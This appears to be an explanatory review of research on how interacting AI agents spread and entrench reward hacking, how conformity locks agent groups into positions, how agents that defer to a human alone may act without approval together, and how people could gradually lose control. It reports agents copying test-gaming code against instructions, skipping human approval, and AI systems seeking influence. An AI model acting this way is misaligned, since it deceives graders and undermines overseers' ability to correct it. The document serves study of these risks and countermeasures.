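# How interacting AI agents can reinforce misalignment and weaken human oversight

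## What the concern is and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it plan, act with tools, observe the result and continue. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions of one affect the others through messages, shared files, markets or a shared environment. Such systems were still fairly rare when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) surveyed their dangers, though groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. By November 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) had described agents that routinely read and build on one another's work.

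The concern about interacting AI agents has two parts. First, agents that copy and grade one another's work may reinforce one another's misaligned behaviour, so that a fault in one spreads to many. Second, the people responsible for the agents may delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer easily correct the result. Both can happen without an outside attacker or a plan by any AI to seize power. The concern about delegation, when applied to society as a whole, is called gradual disempowerment.

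Each development can also make the other worse. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, so as output grows, a fixed staff of reviewers gives each item less attention. More bad output then gets into the shared files and training sets from which other agents take their examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose agents copy every flawed piece of work into two new ones, and reviewers remove 60 per cent of flawed pieces before they are copied. A hundred flawed pieces then lead to 80 in the next round and 64 in the one after. If the volume of work doubles and the same reviewers catch only 30 per cent, a hundred flawed pieces lead to 140, then 196. The propagation factor, by which a small share of bad outputs grows or shrinks at each round of copying, has risen from 0.8 to 1.4, although no agent behaves any worse than before.

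*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes such a cycle at the firms that build AI. Each generation of agents helps to build the next and may pass its misalignment on to a more capable successor, while staff review only a small subset of what the agents do, usually after a first review by other AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how training could also contribute. Developers commonly tune agents on human feedback, so when reviewers grow passive the feedback gets worse, and the next version may learn to win approval in ways that weaken reviewers' judgement further. Both papers argue for a mechanism that might be interrupted if a developer catches the flaw between generations or a visible failure makes reviewers attentive again. Measurements are needed to show how often that happens.

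### Basic terms

Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers, users or society intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as a propensity of the AI. The difference matters once agents work in groups, because a model with unchanged weights (the numbers fixed in training) may behave well alone and badly in a group. Researchers have to infer the propensity from the behaviour they observe in experiments.

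Much of the experimental work concerns reward hacking, a kind of misalignment in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the task. Agents could do far more serious things, but researchers can count instances of reward hacking. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the test, which its instructions explicitly prohibited.

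In a reinforcing loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, when one agent cheats and its work is accepted, other agents start to cheat, and when their work is accepted too, still more follow. In a balancing loop, the effect weakens its cause, as when engineers discover an incident of cheating and repair the faulty test. Most organisations contain both kinds of loop, and much of the disagreement about AI agents is about which kind will run faster.

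Contagion is the spread of a behaviour from one agent to another through contact, without an outside attacker at each step. It can happen through conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt what it sees most others doing or saying, though a single example may be enough. Entrenchment is the persistence of a behaviour after its original cause is gone. If a habit spreads through a thousand agents but disappears when an engineer deletes the file that caused it, it was contagious but not entrenched. To show entrenchment, an experimenter has to remove the original cause and check that the behaviour continues.

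Human oversight is people's practical ability to see what AI systems do, understand it, and stop or change it. Bengio and colleagues define a human in the loop as a person who reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out. A firm can have such a person and still have little oversight if that person cannot follow what they are approving. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves, also weakens oversight. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Correction depends on both oversight and corrigibility, because people must notice a fault and the system must let them fix it. A countermeasure is anything meant to stop, slow or reverse one of the harmful loops.

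### A reinforcing loop in a simple model

Predictive policing is a small, well-understood example that involves no language model. Software sends patrols where past records forecast crime, and the crimes officers find there are added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this process to an urn holding balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B. The mix of colours represents the crime recorded so far. Each day the model draws a ball, sends its single officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour. Crime in the unvisited area adds no ball.

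Let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area, and x the share of balls that belong to A. The chance that the next new ball belongs to A is then

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B),

when an accurate record would need λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The extra x is the loop: the record reflects where officers went as well as what they found. If the rates differ, the share moves on average in the direction of (λ_A − λ_B)x(1 − x). That expression keeps the same sign for every mixed urn, so the movement ends only when one area has all the patrols. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the model sends every patrol to the slightly worse area in the long run, with probability 1.

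When the two areas have equal rates, the share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The model never learns that the areas are identical. This is close to pure entrenchment, because nothing about the areas now supports the difference between their shares.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn on data from Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. Counting residents' reports as heavily as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not remove it. The simulated shares settled near the true rates when the model discounted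 each discovery by the likelihood that a patrol would be there to make it. For example, if police go to an area nine days in ten, the model should discard nine in ten of the incidents they find there.

These results come from a model that assumes officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Real records are less accurate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail on them. But the assumption also makes the result stronger, because the feedback loop runs away even with accurate records. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) cites these simulations to show that flawless individual parts do not guarantee a sound system.

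AI agents resemble the urn in that they look at accepted work to choose a method, and accepted work that uses a method accumulates where agents already use it. The comparison is imperfect because a language model has instructions to follow and may report a faulty test, whereas the urn can only add balls. Whether agents behave enough like the urn for the comparison to hold is an empirical question.

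### A framework for risks among many agents

Hammond and colleagues give the broadest survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact. They exclude risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system, including the problem of aligning one model, and group the rest by what the agents are trying to achieve.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, one model was trained on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which call for moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competing sellers. This matters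 for oversight because many plans for supervising advanced AI use one system to check another and depend on the two not working together.

Seven risk factors underlie these three failure modes. Three matter less here: information asymmetries (some agents know what others do not), problems of commitment and trust, and multi-agent security, which concerns attacks that exploit the presence of many agents. The other four describe how a behaviour could spread, persist or change character in a group.

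Selection pressures determine which behaviours survive. They include training and the choices developers and customers make about which agents to keep. When survival depends on a flawed grade, reward hacking has an advantage over honest work.

Network effects arise from the pattern of connections between agents. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions about the original the model could still answer from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite did modest damage, so testing any one step would not have revealed the total loss. The experiment was small and used a model now long out of date, so the rate of decay is weak evidence about current systems.

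Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep adapting to one another. They include feedback loops, which can "amplify or dampen" a system's behaviour, and abrupt shifts, in which a small further change moves a whole group to a different stable state. The threshold for such a shift is called a tipping point.

Emergent agency occurs when a group develops goals or capabilities that none of its members has, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues called discussion of it "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Emergent agency deserves much less weight than the other three.

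The framework classifies risks without giving their probabilities. It matters most in practice for testing, because developers have mostly evaluated models one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws on the same risk factors and argues that single-agent safety tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

### Four channels, and what evidence can establish about them

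A loop requires a channel through which behaviour reaches another agent or a person and comes back. Four such channels are worth treating separately because different evidence bears on each. Mathematical models apply to all four and can show under what conditions a loop would grow, but not whether those conditions hold. Recorded cases can show that a loop has occurred outside the laboratory, though they seldom isolate its cause.

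Agents influence each other most quickly through messages and shared work, because one agent posts code or a comment and others read it during the same job. Researchers can recreate this setting almost exactly and change one thing at a time. Vaid showed agents an identical piece of cheating code and changed only the label that recorded whether it had been accepted. Agents copied the code far more often when it was labeled as accepted, and the label must be the reason because nothing else differed. Tests of countermeasures also help identify causes, since if blocking a message reduces cheating, the message was helping to spread it. Neither kind of experiment measures how often this happens in ordinary workplaces. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

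Influence through memory and training data is slower. Notes that an agent saves may shape its next task, and text that models produce may enter the training data for later models. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn that errors and biases could compound this way with each generation of models, and that people hired to label training data sometimes pass the job to AI models. Experimenters can train one model on another's output and measure what carries over, but the effect is harder for outsiders to judge in commercial training. Model-generated data can degrade later models, but Kolt and colleagues also note that it was central to the development of reasoning models, so its presence alone doesn't prove harm.

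AI judges and allocators form a third channel. A judge grades or approves work, while an allocator decides who receives money, computing time or attention, much as the policing software distributed patrols. Kolt and colleagues expect new loops as AI models increasingly evaluate the safety of other models. Testing a judge on work of known quality can measure its errors and preferences. The effect of those errors after many rounds of selection depends on how much weight the verdicts carry and how often somebody audits them, so it can't be determined by testing the judge alone.

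With human reliance, people check agents' work less, approve more of it and may lose the skill to do it themselves. Their approvals then shape what agents do next. Studies of supervisors can measure how many faults people miss under given conditions, but they cannot show that an institution would lose control over the course of a decade. The case for that longer-term loss rests mainly on arguments from history and incentives. People also sometimes rely on machines too little. Osoba and colleagues describe child-welfare caseworkers who overrode a risk model more often than its record justified, even though it was more accurate than the previous practice.

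The slow channels also make it hard to decide when to intervene. Kolt and colleagues compare AI policy to epidemic control, where border closures do the most good early, while information is still poor. If the loops through training data and human reliance behave like that, conclusive evidence may arrive only after the easiest time to intervene has passed. But if balancing loops are strong, acting early could burden useful systems for little gain.

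## Mathematical models of how misconduct spreads and locks in

Mathematical models of AI agents describe the same kind of loop as the policing urn, but they use quantities that researchers can measure by querying a language model, such as how often it copies a bad example or how closely it follows a majority. Researchers can then use these measurements to calculate the threshold at which misconduct grows or locks in.

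### When copied hacks multiply

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, analyse a chain of coding agents. Each agent writes solutions to programming tasks, and an automated grader passes some of them. The next agent looks at a few of the passing solutions before it writes its own. Some of these examples are reward hacks (hacks for short) that the grader wrongly accepted. The share of hacks among passing solutions may rise or fall from one agent to the next, and three numbers decide which:

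- k, the number of examples an agent sees;
- θ₁, the chance that it writes a hack when exactly one of those examples is a hack;
- u₀, the chance that it writes a passing solution when none of them is.

Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are hacks. An agent that draws k examples at random will see exactly one hack with a probability of about kx, and will so rarely see two that the case can be ignored. Having seen one, it writes a hack with probability θ₁, so new hacks make up about kxθ₁ of its attempts. Its other passing solutions make up about u₀ of its attempts. Since only passing solutions reach the next agent, the new share of hacks is about kxθ₁ divided by u₀. Each round therefore multiplies the share by

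R = kθ₁ / u₀.

This is the propagation factor. A small share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

Suppose an agent sees five examples, adopts a hack 10 per cent of the time when only one of them is a hack, and otherwise succeeds on 40 per cent of its attempts. R is then 5 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 1.25, and a 1 per cent share of hacks grows to about 3 per cent in five rounds. If the tasks were easier and the agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time, R would be 0.625 and the share would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The agent is equally willing to cheat in both cases, but more honest solutions dilute the hacks in the second. Hacks should therefore spread most easily on tasks that agents find hard. The effect of greater capability is less clear, because a better coder solves more tasks honestly but is also better at carrying out a hack it has seen.

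Suppose a reviewer removes a share c of the hacks before the next agent sees them. The factor falls to R(1 − c), and growth stops when c exceeds 1 − 1/R, or 20 per cent in the example. Epidemiologists use the same expression for the share of people who must be immune before a disease dies out.

This removal threshold assumes that the reviewer never rejects honest work. Hu and colleagues derive a more general result, in which a reviewer accepts a fraction a_H of the hacks and a fraction a_N of the other passing solutions, and the factor becomes R × a_H/a_N. Rejecting honest work raises this factor because it removes solutions that dilute the hacks. In the example, a reviewer who rejects half of the honest solutions has to catch more than 60 per cent of the hacks to stop growth. A reviewer who rejects hacks and honest work at the same rate has no effect on R, however strict they are.

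The derivation assumes that agents draw their examples at random and that only the number of hacked examples affects what they do. It also assumes that these response rates stay the same along the chain and that no agent hacks without having seen a hack. If agents sometimes invent hacks themselves, they keep restarting the process even when R is below 1.

R also applies only when hacks are a small share of the examples in circulation. An agent might ignore one bad example but follow several. Suppose an agent that sees five examples writes a hack 5 per cent of the time when one or two of them are hacks, and 80 per cent of the time when three or more are. Suppose also that its honest success rate drops from 40 to 10 per cent in the second case. R is then 0.625, and in one round a 10 per cent share of hacks shrinks to about 6 per cent, but a 60 per cent share grows to about 74 per cent. The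 dividing line is about 27 per cent, so a low R does not stop hacks from spreading in a group where they are already common.

Hu and colleagues checked the formula against real chains. They estimated R for two Google models by giving them five examples, with either one hack or none among them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks it found hard, R was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example contained comments justifying the hack. Without such comments, it was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. Hacks multiplied only in the chains where the estimate was above 1. The estimate is too imprecise to design a safeguard around. If R is 3.40, a reviewer who never rejects honest work would need to remove 71 per cent of the hacks to stop them multiplying, but the confidence interval gives a range of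 31 to 84 per cent.

In a second test, Hu and colleagues changed the dilution directly by mixing correct solutions into the pool of candidates for Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard-task chains. The formula predicted that hacks would stop multiplying once the added solutions made up about 53 per cent of the pool. Hacks multiplied when no solutions were added, persisted at 36 per cent and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. The test was small, with one model and three chains per condition, but the prediction could easily have failed.

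An R above 1 does not guarantee that a hack survives, because a rare hack can die out by chance. In the first example, a 1 per cent share produces new hacks in about 0.5 per cent of attempts. An agent that makes 100 attempts has only about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one, while an agent that makes 1,000 is almost certain to. A large deployment therefore gives a rare hack many more chances to become established. Hu and colleagues prove that if the conditions for growth hold all along the chain and each agent makes enough attempts, hacks will very probably reach a given share and stay above it for a set number of further rounds. The agent that introduced the hacks takes part only in the first step, so the result shows that hacks can become entrenched as well as spread.

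### How a majority can override a preference

Conformity can also lock a group in. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents conform and used this to predict when a group gets stuck.

The study used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "gun control" versus "gun rights" and "pizza" versus "pasta". In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of all the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answer. The prompt did not instruct them to agree with anyone.

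One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved to self-identification when they started evenly split. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological classification, virtually every group stayed there. With smaller majorities for biological classification, some runs stayed with it and others moved to self-identification. The effect depended on both the topic and the model. Gemma groups always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever their starting point, and groups running Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair.

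To describe these results, let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues found that the chance of an agent choosing A closely follows

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and h measures the agents' bias, which is positive if they lean towards A. Physicists use the same rule for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with each other and with an outside field.

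With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the others support B, it chooses A only 8 per cent of the time, although its bias has not changed.

On average, the group stops shifting when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With these numbers, the equation has two stable solutions, one with about 99 per cent of agents supporting A and one with about 94 per cent supporting B. The dividing point between them is at roughly 72 per cent support for B. A group of 50 agents will tend to stay with B if more than 36 of them start there, and to move to A if fewer do.

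A stronger bias eventually removes the stuck state. De Marzo and colleagues derive the limit as

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, this gives a limit of 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group can stay stuck against its own bias only if h is below this limit, and otherwise always returns to its preferred opinion. At the limit, an agent facing an evenly split group would still choose its preferred opinion about 74 per cent of the time, so the majority can override a fairly strong preference. Raising β to 3 raises the limit to 0.43. If β is 1 or less, no stuck state exists.

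To test the limit, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random opinion pairs for each model and ran ten simulations per pair, starting with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model did not prefer. The formula separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the preferred one. The share of pairs on which a group can get stuck was more than 60 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. These figures count the topics on which a group could stay wrong if something first put it on the wrong side, not the groups that went wrong.

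### Hysteresis and tipping points

When a group has two stable states, the one it settles in depends on its past states, even if its members have no memory. This property is called hysteresis. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated it by adding agents that never changed their opinion. They started with 30 fixed agents supporting one side, reduced the number step by step to zero, increased it to 30 supporting the other side, and then reversed the process. For the gender pair, the group could have either majority with the same number of fixed agents, depending on the direction of the sweep. The majority stayed the same until the number of fixed agents reached a tipping point, then switched abruptly. On average, the observed tipping points closely matched the theory.

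They also showed that a group can stay tipped after the pressure ends. In their example, fixed agents pushed a Gemma group from its preferred side of the gender pair to the other, and the group stayed there after they left. In the same test on renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents could not permanently tip 50 ordinary agents.

The paper calls these results "collective misalignment", which it defines as a departure from the opinion the group would reach by itself. Under this definition, a group that prefers pasta but stays with pizza is misaligned, and so is a group stuck on a harmless option when the model's spontaneous preference is harmful. The experiments therefore show that a group can hold a position against its members' bias, but not that the position is worse for people. De Marzo and colleagues also estimated that bias from agents that saw a list of other agents' opinions, so it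 may differ from what a model would choose if asked alone.

The claim that a small number of agents can tip a group also needs qualification. In the illustrated case, it took 35 fixed agents to tip 50 ordinary ones, or 41 per cent of the combined group. De Marzo and colleagues say that fewer than 10 per cent suffice in some cases. Solving their tipping equation for β = 2 shows that the number depends heavily on the group's existing bias. If the group has no preference, about ten fixed agents tip 50 ordinary ones. If it has a bias of h = 0.2, it takes about 20 to tip the group against that bias, but only two or three to tip it back towards it. Groups are therefore easiest to shift towards what their agents already favour, which is encouraging if the agents' individual preferences are good. However, agents respond to the majority they see, and a small minority can appear much larger by posting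 a great deal.

The S-shaped response appeared with five different prompt wordings and in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The fitted values of β and h changed with the wording, enough to move some topics across the boundary. The models were modest by late 2026 standards, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Each agent saw every other agent's opinion but not the reasons for it.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found similar lock-in with a different design. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's weather or commuting time and measured how likely it was to accept the claim too. This likelihood again followed an S-shaped curve, so a few endorsements had little effect but several more raised it sharply. They separately measured how readily an agent gave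 up a claim it already believed. In simulated networks of 30 agents, establishing a consensus took many permanent believers, but the consensus then survived the removal of all of them. The gap between the support needed to establish a belief and the support needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims.

In Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, lock-in has a second cause, because each agent has access to its current belief and tends to keep it. De Marzo and colleagues' design left this out. Banerjee and Moghaddas also found that borderline claims reached an average of 67 per cent of agents in tightly clustered networks, compared with 43 per cent in random networks with the same number of links. They used two small open models and harmless claims, so the study supports the general pattern more than any particular threshold.

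Small teams may not follow the theory at all, since its equations describe large groups in which chance averages out. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention approached the large-group prediction as simulated populations grew. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that for one combination of model and word pair, outcomes became fully predictable with as few as two agents, but for another, chance still mattered at around 10,000 agents. In one case, a model's individual preference reversed only in groups of six or more. A team of five agents may therefore behave differently from both a single agent and a large group.

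### Agents that would wait alone but act together

A group can also escape oversight without copying or conformity. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that would each defer to a human when alone may stop deferring when they interact.

The starting point is a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth. The human usually approves good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting lets the agent benefit from the human's knowledge, but the human may make a mistake. In this model, an agent is corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by acting at once or switching itself off.

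Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let b measure how erratic the human's choices are. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/2b.

An agent waits when it is uncertain, but not when it is confident and its overseer is erratic. When σ and b are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

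With two agents, the outcome depends on how their actions combine. If the value of both acting is the sum of the two separate values, the other agent's contribution is the same whatever the first agent does, so it does not affect the first agent's decision. Any number of agents that are corrigible alone are then also corrigible together. In other cases, an agent that expects the other to act has to consider how much value its own action would add. Suppose its action has an expected value of 0.4 alone, but the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15. Acting then adds an expected 0.55, which is above the limit, so an agent that would have waited alone now prefers to act. An interaction that reduced the joint value could instead make a confident agent wait.

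In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign and can launch it, ask a marketing manager or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Each cell lists agent 1's expected payoff first and agent 2's second.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
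|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent expects a slightly higher payoff from asking (0.49) than from launching (0.48). But if agent 2 asks, agent 1 expects more from launching (0.41) than from asking (0.39), because the manager might approve only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also expects more from launching (0.10) than from asking (0.03). Both launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change alone. Yet both agents expect a higher payoff if both ask than if both launch.

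An earlier version of the paper describes a simpler case involving two countries' cyber-defence agents. Agrawal and colleagues assigned each agent a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. In either situation, neither agent would change its choice alone, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. A reliable way to commit to waiting could be enough to keep humans in control here. In the advertising example, the commitment would also have to be binding, because agent 1 gains by launching even when it knows that agent 2 will ask.

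The theorem shows that such failures are possible, and Agrawal and colleagues report finding them under several other ways of combining payoffs. Their analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, have fixed beliefs and answer to one overseer. It also assumes that each agent calculates expected payoffs and can override its off switch, which may not describe language models well. Even so, the result means that a developer cannot infer that a group will defer to people just because each member does. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, treats corrigibility as one of many safety properties that can be lost in this way when agents form groups.

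### From conditions to frequencies

Researchers have to measure case by case how often the conditions for growth or lock-in hold. An estimate of R from one model on hard programming tasks does not apply to another workplace, where agents may see different examples and people may correct faults in between. The same is true of a conformity score obtained with one prompt, or a payoff table that researchers wrote to illustrate a theorem.

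The rate at which misconduct first appears is especially hard to estimate. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, separate it from the rates at which agents adopt misconduct from others and recover from it. They point out that a small sample of normal runs cannot measure very rare events. If 100 runs produce no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 30,000 cases in a million runs. Wu and colleagues tested whether an agent would continue misconduct they had placed in its context, and they acknowledge that this does not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to follow a behaviour through several agents without supplying it again at each step, and count how often it dies out.

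## The argument that people lose influence step by step

In the off-switch game, a human overseer can always approve or block an action. The gradual disempowerment thesis is that people might give up this control through many separate decisions, each of which seems sensible to whoever makes it. The argument relies mostly on history and incentives, and critics dispute several of its steps.

### Two earlier versions

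*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals they cannot. Software can learn by trial and error to lower reported crime, but it is much harder to tell whether it has prevented crime. As AI grows more capable, police software might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and company software might raise profits by manipulating customers. At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to repair by reasoning about it, so they leave the repairs to trial and error as well, judged by another measure. Christiano expected no clear moment of alarm, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

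The second part of the post describes AI systems that seek influence. They would do well in training because good performance would help them gain influence, and they would stay useful until a war or some other shock made recovery impossible. In a comment, Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's wording misled readers about the outcome, in which AI systems control military force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication and suggested that the gradual loss of influence before the takeover might last only about a year.

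*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) moved attention from the AI systems to the competition between their owners. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they can operate without human workers or customers. In other versions, engineers are replaced before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the outcome is the same because competition replaces whatever is slowest. On this view, fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the process.

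The story barely explains why a company's AI would keep expanding production that its owners do not want. Competition between companies could lead to this even if every AI obeys its board. Suppose every board reviews its AI manager's decisions once a week. One board drops the review to close deals faster, and the others follow to keep up. Every board would prefer that all of them had kept the review. The advertising agents in the off-switch game faced the same problem, and a binding agreement would solve it in both cases.

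### The argument in full

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped the assumption that any AI seeks power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's labour, taxes, attention and consent.
2. AI can increasingly replace people in supplying what these systems need.
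3. Competition rewards firms and states that delegate more to AI and punishes those that hold back.
4. As the need for people falls, their deliberate steering loses force too, and AI may pursue whatever harmful incentives already exist more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can weaken the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's influence could shrink until they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently. The argument depends heavily on the word "partly" in the first premise. Removing the need for labour does limited damage if institutions serve people mainly because of law, ownership and moral conviction, but those protections may be weaker than they look if institutions serve people mainly out of need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen a society that did not need its people,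 which makes the size of this effect hard to judge.

The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. AI could also take over the tasks that workers would move to. Expectations may speed this up. If students expect AI to do accounting, fewer of them train as accountants, and firms that cannot find accountants buy more AI. In one simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers are safe.

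People may lose influence before AI agents compete with them directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people working alone will first be outcompeted by people working with AI. If the people working with AI let its values shape their output, the work may drift from human values even while a person nominally does it.

In culture, the argument concerns which ideas survive. Until now, every idea has needed people to sustain it, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with their communities. AI systems that write, select and recommend material could keep such a creed going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues offer a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, and the posts entered the training data of later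 models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the persona even in models from other companies. This reinforcing loop did little harm, and companies now usually correct it by adjusting their products.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to educate their citizens and extend their rights. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a cruel rule leniently. AI could weaken all of these checks at once by generating tax revenue, staffing the security forces and applying the law. The best historical comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens. But income that does not depend on citizens removes only one pressure on a government and does not determine how it will behave. Norway, for example, built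 its democratic institutions before it found oil and remains a democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but decide less and less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to secure food, land or basic freedom. Relative disempowerment is much easier to derive from the premises, because absolute disempowerment also requires that nobody with power still cares whether people can eat.

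### Why one system might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and public opinion can carry harmful influence as well as restrain it. Voters might use the state to restrain an economy that drifts away from human interests, and public opinion might restrain the state in the same way. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both regulation and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, then use the extra profit to pay for more.

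The AI researcher Tom Davidson asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the loop should run in a harmful direction. The three systems start out serving people reasonably well, so they might just as easily help one another continue to do so. Mutual influence alone doesn't determine the direction, because a reinforcing loop amplifies whichever change comes first. Kulveit and colleagues need a separate cause of harmful change, and they identify one in incentives that all three systems share. Delegation saves firms money, makes states stronger and gives individuals tireless companions. The mutual-reinforcement argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that these incentives outweigh people's reasons to keep control.

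A second reply is that using one system to restrain another can shift the burden onto the first. If the state makes up for lost wages, people depend on it more at a time when it depends on them less. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect citizens, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help with both problems, but would leave the state more exposed to cultural drift.

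### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxation shows how these steps could follow one another. In an invented example, a government starts with a revenue of 100, with 80 coming from taxes on people's wages and spending and 20 from company profits. If a quarter of the population refused to work or pay, the government would lose 20 per cent of its revenue.

AI then replaces most workers and the economy grows. Government revenue rises to 150, with 30 from people and 120 from the profits of automated companies. The same refusal now costs the government 7.5, or 5 per cent of its income. People can still vote, but the share of government income they can withhold by striking has fallen by three-quarters.

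The government then uses the new revenue to pay every household a generous allowance. This restores living standards and appears to solve the economic problem, but most families now depend on a payment that the government can reduce, so leverage has shifted from citizens to the state.

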